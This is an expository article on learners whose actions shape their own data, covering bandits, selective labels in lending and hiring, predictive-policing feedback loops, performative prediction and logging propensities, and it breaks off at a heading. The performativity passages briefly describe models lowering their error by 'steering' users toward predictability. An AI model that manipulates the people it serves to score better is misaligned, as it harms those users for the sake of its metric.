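# Active and passive learning when a learner's own actions shape its data

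## How a learner's actions come to shape its data

A weather forecaster sees tomorrow's weather whatever the forecast was, while a lender sees whether an applicant repays only after granting the loan. Both can learn by comparing predictions with outcomes, and a statistician could fit the same kind of model to either record, but the lender's own decisions determine which outcomes its record includes. If the lender refuses every applicant under 25, it gets no data on how people under 25 repay, so it can't learn from its record whether the rule is a mistake.

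Most statistical and machine learning theory was built for the forecaster's position. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out in *Performative Prediction* (2023), it assumes that a model's predictions don't change the process that generates the data. Systems that learn while they act are in the lender's position. They include recommendation services, robots, clinical trials that shift patients towards the treatment that seems to be working, and language models that train on their own outputs. Statisticians, control engineers and computer scientists came to the problem separately, which is one reason its terminology is inconsistent.

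### Who produces the data, and what the actions are for

The words "active" and "passive" combine two questions. The first is who produces the data. The content of *outside data* (also called exogenous data) does not depend on the learner's own actions, while *self-generated data* (endogenous, or adaptively collected) come from those actions. The second is whether anyone chooses actions for what they will reveal. In *active learning* some actions are chosen at least partly for that purpose, while in *passive learning* none are, whoever collects the data. The two answers can vary independently, so four kinds of learner are possible.

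| | Passive: no action aims at information | Active: some actions aim at information |
|---|---|---|
| **Outside data** | A model fitted to outside data, such as a weather model | A learner that asks for labels without changing the world |
| **Self-generated data** | A greedy learner, such as a lender that grants exactly the loans that look profitable | An exploring learner, such as a lender that also grants a few doubtful loans to see what happens |

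Outside data can help a learner evaluate actions it never took. Suppose a shop starts the day with 5 items, orders 3 more, and then meets a demand for 6. It ends with 2, and if it had ordered only 1, it would have ended with none. The shop can work that out without trying it, because customers wanted 6 items either way. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, build on this kind of replay, in which the shop can use one record of demand to score every possible ordering rule. To do this, the shop must know its costs and how orders and demand change its stock, and it must observe demand, not only sales.

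The greedy learner is the easiest to misclassify, because its actions produce all of its data, yet whatever it learns is a by-product of actions it took for other reasons. The label-asker is the reverse case. Given a set of unlabelled medical scans, it might ask a radiologist about the ones it finds hardest to classify, but asking doesn't change whether a tumour is there. Zhu, Castro and colleagues, in *Human Active Learning*, compared people who could query for examples of a category with people who received random ones. Those who could query learned better and faster, though they gained less from querying than machine algorithms do. The label-asker's place in the table is not clear-cut, since its questions determine which answers are recorded. For example, a record of only the hard scans is a poor guide to how common tumours are among all scans.

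Textbooks on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning concerned with acting for reward) use "passive" in another sense, for a learner that evaluates a fixed policy, or rule for picking its actions. In Gao's *Reinforcement Learning Part 1* (2021), such an agent follows its given rule around a grid and counts the outcomes of its moves. If moving down has worked 3 times in 5, and works again on the next try, the estimated chance of success goes from 0.6 to 0.667. Gao classes the greedy agent as *active* because it chooses its own actions, whereas the table above classes it as passive because it chooses none of them for information. Conversely, a learner whose fixed policy includes a few random trials for the sake of information is passive in the textbook sense but belongs in the table's active column.

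### Three routes from action to data

An action can determine which outcome the learner sees. The lender is in this situation, and so is an employer, who sees job performance only for the candidates it hires. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*, and *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates it to bandit problems, where a learner sees only the result of the action it took. Learning theory has a simple version called *apple tasting*, in which the learner predicts whether each apple is good and finds out only if it predicts "good" and eats the apple.

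Suppose a learner is offered 10,000 apples, 100 from each of 100 varieties, and at most one variety is good. Eating a bad apple counts as a mistake, and so does passing over a good one. A learner that is told the truth about every apple can predict "bad" until it is told otherwise, and makes at most one mistake. A learner that is told only about the apples it eats must either taste every variety, making roughly 100 mistakes, or leave some varieties untasted when any of them might hold 100 good apples. Either way, its worst-case number of mistakes is on the order of 100, the square root of 10,000. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) proves that square-root growth, up to logarithmic factors, is the best worst-case rate for a family of such problems, even when the learner may choose the order in which it considers the apples.

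An action can also determine which situations the learner meets next. A program that learns to drive by copying an expert gets almost all its training examples from the middle of the road, because the expert drives there. When the program drives on its own, a small steering error makes it drift towards the verge, where it has no examples to copy, so it errs again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a program that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert meets can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes when it acts on its own for $T$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that allows 10 mistakes per run, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. They propose letting the learner drive, then asking the expert what the learner should have done in the situations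 it reached.

A learner's action can also change the people or system it measures. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a bank whose estimate of a client's creditworthiness sets the client's interest rate, which then changes the client's finances. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this influence of a prediction on its own target *performativity*. A prediction can be self-fulfilling, as when a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video and gets the click by displaying it prominently. It can also be self-negating, as when a traffic service predicts a clear road and so sends enough drivers onto it to congest it.

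A public forecast that affects the outcome can still come true if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed this in 1954, after the economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that the effect of forecasts on outcomes made economic forecasting impossible. Suppose a road fills to 90% of capacity when the forecast is 0%, and fills by half a percentage point less for each point of forecast traffic. Then a forecast of 60% produces traffic of 60%. However, performativity does mean that accuracy can't be taken as a sign of understanding. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to reach a low error. *Learning* means fitting people as they currently are, and *steering* means moving them to where the model predicts well. A recommendation service can lower its error in either way.

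The line between "new situations" and "a changed system" depends partly on what the learner records. If the bank records the client's debts as part of the client's situation, the higher interest rate has led to a new situation, but if it does not, people with identical files seem to have started behaving differently. The routes can also combine. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies a lender whose model both hides the outcomes of refused applicants and changes who those applicants are. Hidden outcomes alone can do a lot of harm. In the paper's simplest example, applicants do not react to the model, yet a single round of retraining on accepted cases can push the model to the far end of its permitted range.

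### The terms, on one delivery route

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a sequential decision problem as a loop in which an agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and chooses again. A bakery van that must reach the market every morning, by the highway or a back road, illustrates the parts of this loop.

The *state* is the information the driver bases the choice on, such as the weather and the day of the week. The *action* is the road the driver takes. The *reward* is the number the driver wants to maximize, here the negative of the travel time. The *policy* is the rule the driver uses to choose an action from what they have observed, such as "back road if dry, highway if wet". A *model* is an estimate of what reward each action brings and what state follows. The driver's model might be a table of expected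 travel times for each road in each kind of weather.

Without the weather, the driver's choice is a *bandit problem*, a repeated choice among options where the learner sees only the chosen option's reward. A driver who takes the highway never finds out how the back road was that morning. Suppose the highway averages 30 minutes and the back road 25, but the one time the driver tried the back road, a tractor was in front and the trip took 38. *Exploitation* means acting for the most reward on present estimates, which here means taking the highway. *Exploration* means acting to gain information, such as by trying the back road again although it looks 8 minutes slower. A *greedy policy* always takes the action that looks best on present estimates, as if they were certain, which control engineers call *certainty equivalence*. The greedy driver treats 38 minutes as the back road's true average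 and stays on the highway. Highway trips give no information about the back road, so the driver never corrects that estimate. *Incomplete learning* occurs when a learner permanently settles on a wrong estimate in this way.

*Regret* measures the cost. It is the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the action taken at time $t$. For the driver it grows by 5 minutes every morning, or 1,250 minutes over 250 mornings. Sometimes only the final choice matters, as when the bakery spends a week on test drives before it prints a timetable. Murphy calls that setting *pure exploration*.

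Other terms describe the data that the driving produces. A *propensity* is the probability that a policy gave to an action when it took that action. If the driver rolls a ten-sided die and takes the back road only on a 1, the back road's propensity is 0.1. *Coverage* is how well a body of data represents the situations and actions that a new policy would meet, so a log of summer mornings has poor coverage for a winter rule. (This is unrelated to the coverage of a confidence interval.) Trips are *on-policy data* if they were made under the rule the driver is now improving, and *off-policy data* if they were made under a different rule, such as last year's or another driver's. The bakery is doing *offline learning* if it works out a new rule from old logs without sending out a van. A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which decisions change the data, the data change the model, and the model changes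 the next decisions. For example, if every van in town follows an app onto the back road, the back road slows down, the app's estimates change, and the vans all return to the highway.

### Early history

Statistical work on the subject begins with Thompson (1933), *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, which worked out how to judge from two small samples which of two treatments is more likely to succeed, to help plan further research. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, observed that statistical theory had until recently dealt only with experiments whose samples were fixed in advance, and asked what happens when each observation can determine where the next one comes from. In his example, a player chooses which of two coins of unknown bias to toss each time and wins a dollar for every head. Picking one coin at random and sticking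 with it can lose up to 50 cents a toss, on average, compared with always tossing the better coin. Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails lowers that maximum to 17.2 cents. Robbins described this shortfall, now called regret, as a loss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs". He also showed that the loss per toss can shrink to zero in the long run if the player returns to each coin at rare, prearranged times, however poor its results have been.

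The problem also arose in control engineering. In a series of papers in 1960 and 1961, listed in the Institute of Control Sciences' *Alexander A. Feldbaum*, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum proposed using the same action both to control a system and to investigate it so as to control it better later. He called this *dual control*. Unlike an ordinary adaptive controller, which uses only past observations, a dual controller also takes into account the observations it has yet to make, according to *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Probing helps only if the controller's actions can change the accuracy of later estimates as well as the state of the system, which engineers call the *dual effect*. When the dual effect is present, finding the best dual controller is intractable in general, according to *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026),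 so engineers use approximations.

Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, give a case small enough to follow by hand. A controller has two moves in which to keep a quantity $x$ near zero:

$$x(k+1) = 0.7\,x(k) + b\,u(k) + 3.5 + \text{noise}$$

The controller starts at $x = 0$ and chooses the control $u$ without knowing $b$, the strength of its control. Its estimate of $b$ is 0, with a variance of 0.5. A certainty-equivalent controller treats that estimate as exact, so it sets $u = 0$ to avoid the cost of a control that would have no effect. It then observes 3.5 plus noise, which carries no information about $b$, so its estimate is still 0 at the second move. The average cost is 24.10. In simulations, the best first move is $u = 1.67$, with a cost of 17.60, because the system's response then provides information about $b$ in time for the second move.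 Bar-Shalom and Tse's own approximate dual controller chose 2.40, with a cost of 18.70.

Probing mattered much less in the six other cases they simulated. Caution about the uncertain $b$ mattered more than probing in those cases, and the simpler methods benefited from what Bar-Shalom and Tse call "accidental learning" from ordinary control. In one case, their dual controller did slightly worse than certainty equivalence, at 0.681 against 0.656.

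## Recognising the loop and recording what is needed to study it

Someone who builds or audits a learning system can often find its feedback loops before looking at any model, by working out how each record came to exist. There are three steps:

1. Trace each kind of record back to the decisions that had to go a certain way for it to exist. A repayment record needs a loan, and a record of a drug offence usually needs an officer who was there to see it.
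2. Ask what the record would contain if the decision had gone the other way. The shop in the previous section would have met the same demand whatever it ordered, so its demand figures are outside data. If the record would be different or missing, the decisions shape the data.
3. Count how often each group and each action appears in each period, and compare the counts with everyone who was eligible. A group that makes up 8% of applicants and none of this year's loans has vanished from the data but not from the population.

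PredPol, a program that forecasts crime for police departments, shows why the second step matters. Its formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats an explanation of why the formula suits earthquakes better than policing: "you have seismographs everywhere", whereas officers discover crime only where they are.

A missing outcome may exist but be hidden, or it may never have occurred, and *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for both cases. An untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, and a later test may show which. (The medical literature calls the resulting error in estimates of a test's accuracy *verification bias*, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026).) But an applicant who was refused a loan has no repayment history on it.

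### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose two districts, East and West, have equal crime, but East has 11 recorded incidents and West has 10. Each day the police send a patrol to the district with more records, and it finds one incident wherever it goes. After 100 days, East has 111 recorded incidents and West still has 10. East's share of recorded crime has risen from 52% to 92%, although every new record describes a real incident.

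The three steps reveal the loop here. Each new record needed a patrol, the same patrols in West would have produced counts of 11 and 110, and West has had no new entry for 100 days. Dividing new incidents by patrol days only partly helps. It gives East a rate of one incident a day, but West has zero incidents over zero patrol days, so its rate is undefined.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed a milder rule, which sends patrols to each district in proportion to its recorded crime. The basic model has one officer and two districts, and represents the records as an urn with red balls for one district and black balls for the other. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The model uses only crime counts and assumes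 that the officer finds crime at the visited district's true rate. It leaves out reports from residents and any deterrent effect of patrols.

With equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. For East and West, starting at 11 and 10, the average long-run share is 52% with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, so a permanent split of 40 to 60 or 65 to 35 would not be unusual, and further patrolling would not correct it. When crime rates differ even slightly, the split becomes more extreme. If one district has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the model ends up sending all patrols to the 11% district with probability 1. A split in proportion to crime, the goal Ensign and colleagues set, would send 52% of patrols there.

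Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues measured this effect using figures for Oakland from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. The area with the most drug incidents on record had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimates of actual drug use from public health data were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. If patrols are split between the area with the most records and the one with the second most, the correct share for the first is 56.7%. A system that uses only incidents officers discover sends it 100%. When discovered and reported incidents are weighted equally, the paper's limiting formula gives about 60%, which is slightly too high. This result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate.

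Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some records. If 90% of patrols go to East, the police discard 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in West. East then contributes $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ of its crime rate to the data and West contributes $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ of its own, so the records grow in proportion to crime. This resembles propensity weighting, which a later section covers. They also tested the filter on a simulated PredPol, retrained daily on the past 180 days, in 300 year-long runs. Deployments were still noisy with the filter but centred on the correct shares, whereas without it they fluctuated wildly from run to run. The filter can't correct the 111-to-10 case, because West has no new incidents to keep.

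A newer simulation suggests that older methods have the same problem. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore with predictive software and with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with high past crime. Both developed feedback loops. Predictive policing was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the more biased of the two in a longer run. When trained on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, PredPol and one hot-spot method sent a growing share of officers to White neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern that Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. The direction of a loop seems to depend a good deal on the local starting data.

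Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and co-workers that casts doubt on the assumption about residents' reports. Districts where victims reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of their actual crime rate. Police decisions affect data on reported crime less than data on crime that police discover themselves, but reported crime still depends on somebody deciding to call.

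### Evidence from real patrols

All of these results come from simulations, which show what would happen under stated rules. Real arrest records are harder to interpret. If one district has 200 arrests a year and another has 100, the first may have twice as much crime or twice as many patrols, and the counts would be the same either way.

*Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023; journal version November 2025) measured how much time police spend in different neighbourhoods, which arrest records leave out. It used phone locations to follow nearly 10,000 officers in 21 large American cities, and found that police spent 0.27% more time in a neighbourhood for each additional percentage point of Black residents. Adjusting for violent crime and socioeconomic conditions reduced this disparity but did not remove it.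 According to a press summary, *New study shows which neighborhoods police spend* (2023), police presence statistically explains 57% of the higher arrest rate in neighbourhoods with more Black residents. This is good evidence that police watch some neighbourhoods more than others, but it doesn't establish a loop. Officers may be in a neighbourhood because of past arrests there, because residents keep calling them, or for some other reason, and phone locations don't show which.

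In a Los Angeles experiment between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map of 20 small target areas, drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared the arrests on algorithm days and analyst days. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the target areas on algorithm days, but the algorithm's areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions (5.6% on algorithm days against 7.0% on analyst days, and 10.7% against 10.3%) and lower on algorithm days in the third (8.5% against 14.9%). The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly.

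The trial provides only limited evidence against a runaway loop. The algorithm used reported burglaries and car crime rather than arrests, so the most dangerous feedback route, through arrest data, was absent. Also, the two kinds of day alternated within the same divisions, so any bias that built up in the divisions' records would have affected both, and a comparison between days would have missed it. To measure that build-up, a trial would have to assign whole districts to one system for a long period and retrain each system only on its own districts' records.

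*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) uses a natural experiment that comes closer to the mechanism. PredPol divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and directs patrols to those with the highest predicted risk. In November 2019, one large American jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes it forecast, which changed the boxes assigned to officers. The software kept computing the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare similar high-risk places where officers were and were not told to patrol.

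Serious property and violent crime fell by roughly 30%, or about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes from an average of 9.3. Calls about shots fired roughly doubled, rising by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that traffic incidents rose. PredPol used both serious crimes and shots-fired calls as inputs, so patrols lowered a box's future risk score when they prevented burglaries and raised it when they led to more shots-fired calls. Given these estimates, the reduction probably had the larger effect in this jurisdiction, which is the reverse of what happens in the urn. A system trained mostly on offences that officers have to be present to notice would behave more like the urn. Jabri had no data on where patrols went, so the estimates measure the effect of the instruction to patrol rather than of the patrols themselves.

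### Predictions that change what they predict

Jabri's 30% drop is a measured case of the performativity described in the previous section, since the crime forecast changed the crime that occurred. This creates a problem for retraining, because the new model fits the conditions that the old model produced, and deploying the new model then changes those conditions.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues formalised this as *performative prediction*, and Valdrighi and colleagues restate their main results. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that appears once model $\theta$ is in use, and $\ell$ the loss, a measure of prediction error. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces itself:

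$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\left[\ell(\theta)\right]$$

Retraining a stable model returns the same model. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss once its effect on the data counts too:

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{D(\theta)}\left[\ell(\theta)\right]$$

The traffic forecast example from the previous section shows how retraining can find a stable point. Traffic is 90% of capacity when the forecast is 0%, and falls by half a point for each point of forecast. If each new forecast equals the traffic that followed the last one, the forecasts run 0, 90, 45, 67.5, 56.25 and so on, halving their distance from the stable forecast of 60 each round. If drivers react more strongly, so that traffic falls by 1.2 points for each point of forecast, the forecasts alternate between 0 and 90 forever, because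 a forecast of 0 brings traffic of 90 and a forecast of 90 empties the road. A stable forecast of about 41 exists, but retraining from 0 never reaches it.

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem generalises the difference. Let $\epsilon$ measure how far the data move when the model changes, $\beta$ how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data, and $\gamma$ how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Repeated retraining converges to a stable point if

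$$\frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

In the road example, the loss is half the squared error, so $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. The drivers' response is $\epsilon$, so the two cases give 0.5 and 1.2.

Stability is not the same as being the best available. Suppose that at a forecast of 60 the daily traffic has a variance of 40, and that each extra point of forecast makes drivers more predictable and lowers the variance by 6. The stable forecast is still 60, with an average squared error of 40. A forecast of 61⅓ is wrong by 2 points on average, because it produces average traffic of 59⅓, but the variance drops to 32 and the total error to $2^2 + 32 = 36$. The better score comes from steering the drivers. (Whether a learner has an incentive to change its users in this way is a matter for a later section.)

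The theorem also assumes that the learner sees the outcomes of everyone the model affects. Valdrighi and colleagues' example in the previous section showed how badly retraining can go when a lender sees outcomes only for accepted applicants. Their remedy is to keep refused applicants in the training data and assign each one nearly the worst loss consistent with a known range for their chance of repayment. The retrained model then stays within a bounded distance of the stable one, and the bound is tighter when the lender refuses fewer people or can narrow the range. In their simulated lending market, this method gave results close to those of retraining with every outcome visible. However, it needs accurate ranges, which real lenders may not be able to supply for people they have never lent to.

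### Outcomes that exist only for the accepted

Data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain, show how far accepted customers can differ from applicants in general. Monedo counted a loan as bad after three consecutive months of missed payments. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) reports that 39% of the 39,579 loans it granted in the usual way went bad. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused, and 66% of those loans went bad. It had historically accepted 20 to 40% of applications, so these figures imply that roughly 73 to 84% of the people it usually refused would have been bad risks. The scoring model was therefore screening out many bad risks, but the lender could not have learned that rate from its ordinary records, or that perhaps a fifth of those it refused would have repaid.

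The gap also distorts tests of new models. The study measured how well a scoring model ranks applicants, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Estimates based only on accepted applicants had a typical error of 0.123 relative to the model's true performance on the random sample. Filling in the refused applicants' outcomes at random, with probabilities from an existing credit score, cut the error to 0.011. A model trained on the cruder assumption that every refused applicant was bad scored 0.668, worse than the 0.798 of a model that ignored refused applicants. The study's own method, which labelled some of them, scored 0.817.

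Lending research still relies heavily on approved loans. *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), a field study that compares loan officers with AI recommendations for small businesses, starts with 28,198 loans that the officers approved in 2024 and narrows them to a final sample of 18,490. Such a sample can show what would happen if the AI vetoed some of the officers' loans. It can't measure the value the AI could add by accepting businesses that the officers refused, because it has no outcomes for them.

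In hiring, the decision to interview creates the same gap. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company and built two screening models. One picked the applicants most likely to be hired on current estimates, and the other gave extra credit to applicants with uncertain estimates.

| Who selects the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
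|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Greedy model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The company never used either model. Li and colleagues ran them on past applications and could update them only with applicants whom a recruiter had interviewed. The models' hiring rates are estimates that use interviewed applicants to stand in for similar applicants who weren't interviewed. This works if recruiters weren't acting on information missing from the data. Li and colleagues argue that they weren't, since recruiters saw much the same résumé information as the data contained and did not meet applicants before choosing. They also checked this using the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were more lenient than others. Applicants who got past strict screeners did no better afterwards than those who got past lenient ones, which suggests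 that the strict screeners weren't detecting quality not recorded in the data.

### Clicks on what the system chose to show

Recommendation services have selective labels because users can click only on what the service displays. Suppose 10% of viewers would click on either of two videos. The service shows the first video 1,000 times and gets 100 clicks, and shows the second 100 times and gets 10. If it ranks by total clicks, it will show the first video even more often, and that video's lead in clicks will grow. Ranking by clicks per display would place the two videos equally, provided the service also logged the displays that got no clicks.

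People also click more on items at the top of the screen, so a video the service has always placed first may have a higher click rate than a better one in tenth place. The model learns that the top video is good and keeps it at the top. To separate a video's appeal from the effect of its position, the service needs some displays in which the two vary independently, which it can create, for instance, by occasionally swapping neighbouring items at random.

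*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulated services that retrain on clicks their own recommendations produced. Users' choices became more alike without the recommendations becoming more useful to them. In a live service, growing similarity between users is weaker evidence of such a loop, because fashions and news events also make people watch the same things. A comparison group that the current model doesn't influence would help separate these causes.

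### What to log and what a random share buys

The problems above are much easier to study if the system saves a few facts about every decision, including those in which it did nothing. Take a lender that refuses an application:

| Field | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Income, debts and credit score, as they stood at the time | Later updates to the file leak into the explanation of the decision |
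| Options available | Refuse, lend 500 or lend 1,000 | An option that the system never considered looks like one it rejected |
| Action | Refuse | Analysts see only loans, and the refused applicants disappear |
| Propensity | 0.98 | Nobody can tell a near-certain decision from a lucky draw |
| Policy version | Model 14, cut-off 0.30 | A change of rule looks like a change in the applicants |
| Outcome | None, because there was no loan | A missing outcome may end up in the data as a failure or a zero |

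The propensity, the probability that the policy assigns to an action, is the entry teams are most likely to regret omitting. It is available when the system chooses, but if it isn't logged then, analysts have to estimate it later, usually after the model has changed. If the policy is deterministic, the propensity is always 0 or 1, and logging it mainly documents that the record contains no different actions taken in the same situation to compare.

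Making a small share of decisions at random changes that. In the East and West example, suppose that each day there is a 10% chance that the dispatcher tosses a fair coin to choose the district, and otherwise the patrol goes to East. East's propensity is then 0.95 and West's is 0.05. Over 100 days West gets about 5 patrols, so the records end near 106 for East and 15 for West. These raw counts are still badly misleading, but dividing the new incidents, about 95 in East and 5 in West, by the number of patrol days in each district gives the true rate of one per patrol day in both.

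The precision of the estimate depends on the number of random decisions, not on their share of all decisions. If a lender randomly approves 200 applicants it would normally refuse and 70% of the loans go bad, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points. With 20,000 applicants, it is about 0.6. Splitting the 200 into ten groups of 20 widens the margin to about 20 points per group, which is too wide for most questions about fairness. Monedo's figure of 66%, based on 1,967 random approvals, has a margin of about 2 points. Those approvals also led to roughly 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have.

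Henderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Ads*, make a similar case for government. A tax agency learns what a return is missing only by auditing it, and a health inspector learns about a kitchen only by visiting it. Henderson and colleagues argue that choosing some audits or inspections at random lets an agency measure the effect of its system while it is running, and so adjust or abandon it.

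Random exploration tries actions that the policy would normally avoid, and so fills in missing outcomes. A randomised *holdout* instead measures the model's overall effect, by keeping some people or places out of its reach and comparing them with the rest. The units have to be far enough apart, because if patrols merely push burglars into the next street, a street-level holdout will exaggerate the benefit. Jabri checked for this by adding the eight surrounding boxes to each patrolled one, and found that serious crime fell by 19% over the larger area, with no sign of displacement.

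### When an action had no chance of being taken

*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examined 390,644 past applications to LendingClub, an American lending platform. In 180,903 of them the applicant's credit score was below 660, and none of these led to a loan, so the propensity of lending was zero for 46% of applicants. Even if an analyst knew the exact default rate of everyone else, the default rate for all applicants would still be uncertain by 46 percentage points, because LendingClub's records would be the same whether the low scorers would all have repaid or all have defaulted. Another ten years of data under the same rule would not narrow that range.

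Statistical adjustment doesn't solve this. Propensity weighting counts each recorded case as $1/p$ cases, but when $p = 0$ there are no cases to weight. Propensities close to zero are not much better. Mansouri estimates that 75% of LendingClub's applicants had propensities below 0.02, so each loan made to someone in this group would have to represent more than 50 applications. A model can still make a prediction for a score of 620, but only by extrapolating from people with higher scores, and the data contain nothing that could prove the prediction wrong.

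A positive propensity is not always enough either. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers judges and other officials who may act on information that isn't recorded. Suppose a lender grants 25% of applications that look identical on paper, and half of those loans default. If the loan officers chose based on impressions they didn't record, the rejected applicants could have had any default rate, so the rate across all applicants could be anywhere from 12.5% to 87.5%. Approving applications at random prevents this problem, because approval then doesn't depend on what the officer noticed.

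Without them, an analyst can only state an assumption and report the range it implies. Mansouri assumes a limit on how much the odds of default differ between seen and unseen applicants with the same file. If the odds differ by a factor of at most 2, the unseen default rate in the example lies between one third and two thirds, and the overall rate between 37.5% and 62.5%.

To test the approach, Mansouri took 53,367 LendingClub loans with known outcomes, hid some of the outcomes, and compared models by their worst errors. When hidden and visible loans were assumed to behave alike, all 120 comparisons were conclusive, but 16 were wrong. When the odds were allowed to differ by a factor of 3, the true amount, only 37 comparisons were conclusive, and all 37 were correct.

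Recovering hidden outcomes narrows the range further, and how much depends on which ones are recovered. In the same experiment, Mansouri revealed about 16% of the hidden outcomes. Choosing those that contributed most to the uncertainty removed 61% of it, while choosing at random removed 16%.

This is possible only when there is an outcome to recover. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes a cryptocurrency trading system whose operators can check what the price did after the system declined a trade, because the market remains visible. Even then the answer is approximate, because the trade itself might have moved the price. LendingClub's low scorers have no repayments to look up. To learn about such applicants, a lender has to start lending to some of them, and it will then learn about current applicants, who may differ from those it turned away.

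## Deciding whether the learner must explore on purpose

Random approvals such as Monedo's are an expensive way to learn, and some systems don't need to explore on purpose because they learn all they need from decisions they would have made anyway. Others end in incomplete learning, where the estimate settles on a wrong value but looks much like a correct one from outside.

### A good option abandoned after bad luck

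Suppose a learner knows that option A pays off half the time but doesn't know that option B pays off 60% of the time. It starts with B and keeps choosing it as long as B's successes at least equal its failures. Once failures outnumber successes, B's record is below 50%, so the greedy choice is A. Results from A provide no information about B, so the learner never goes back to B.

Let $r$ be the probability that failures ever take the lead. The first trial fails with probability 0.4, which ends the matter at once. With probability 0.6 it succeeds, and failures then have to gain two steps instead of one. Each step has the same probability $r$, so

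$$r = 0.4 + 0.6\,r^2$$

The solutions are 1 and $0.4/0.6 = 2/3$. The smaller one applies because B's lead grows on average and so has some chance of never disappearing. The greedy learner therefore gives up the better option for good in about 67% of runs, including the 40% of runs in which it does so after a single trial.

Now suppose the learner must try B ten times before it may judge. If B succeeds $k$ times, successes lead failures by $2k - 10$. Failures must then make a net gain of $2k - 9$ to outnumber successes, which happens with probability $(2/3)^{2k-9}$.

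| Successes in ten trials | Probability | Chance of abandoning B for good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 16.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 20.1% | 66.7% |
| 6 | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| 7 | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| 8 to 10 | 16.7% | 4.9% |

Multiplying across each row and adding gives about 41%. A hundred compulsory trials would bring it down to 3.5%.

Whether the trials are worthwhile depends on how long the learner will use what it learns from them. Over 1,000 rounds, the ten compulsory trials gain about 25 payoffs on average if B pays off 60% of the time, and lose about one if B pays off 40% of the time. Over 20 rounds they would gain less than one payoff, so the two policies do about equally well.

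The greedy learner corrects its estimate of B if the estimate is too high, because it keeps choosing B and sees the results. If the estimate is too low, it stops choosing B and gets no more data about it. (A later section covers how this asymmetry biases the learner's final estimates.) *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) describes a general version of the problem. For any prior beliefs about two options of unknown quality, there is a positive probability that a greedy learner never explores the better one, in which case it loses a constant amount in every round.

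### How information dries up

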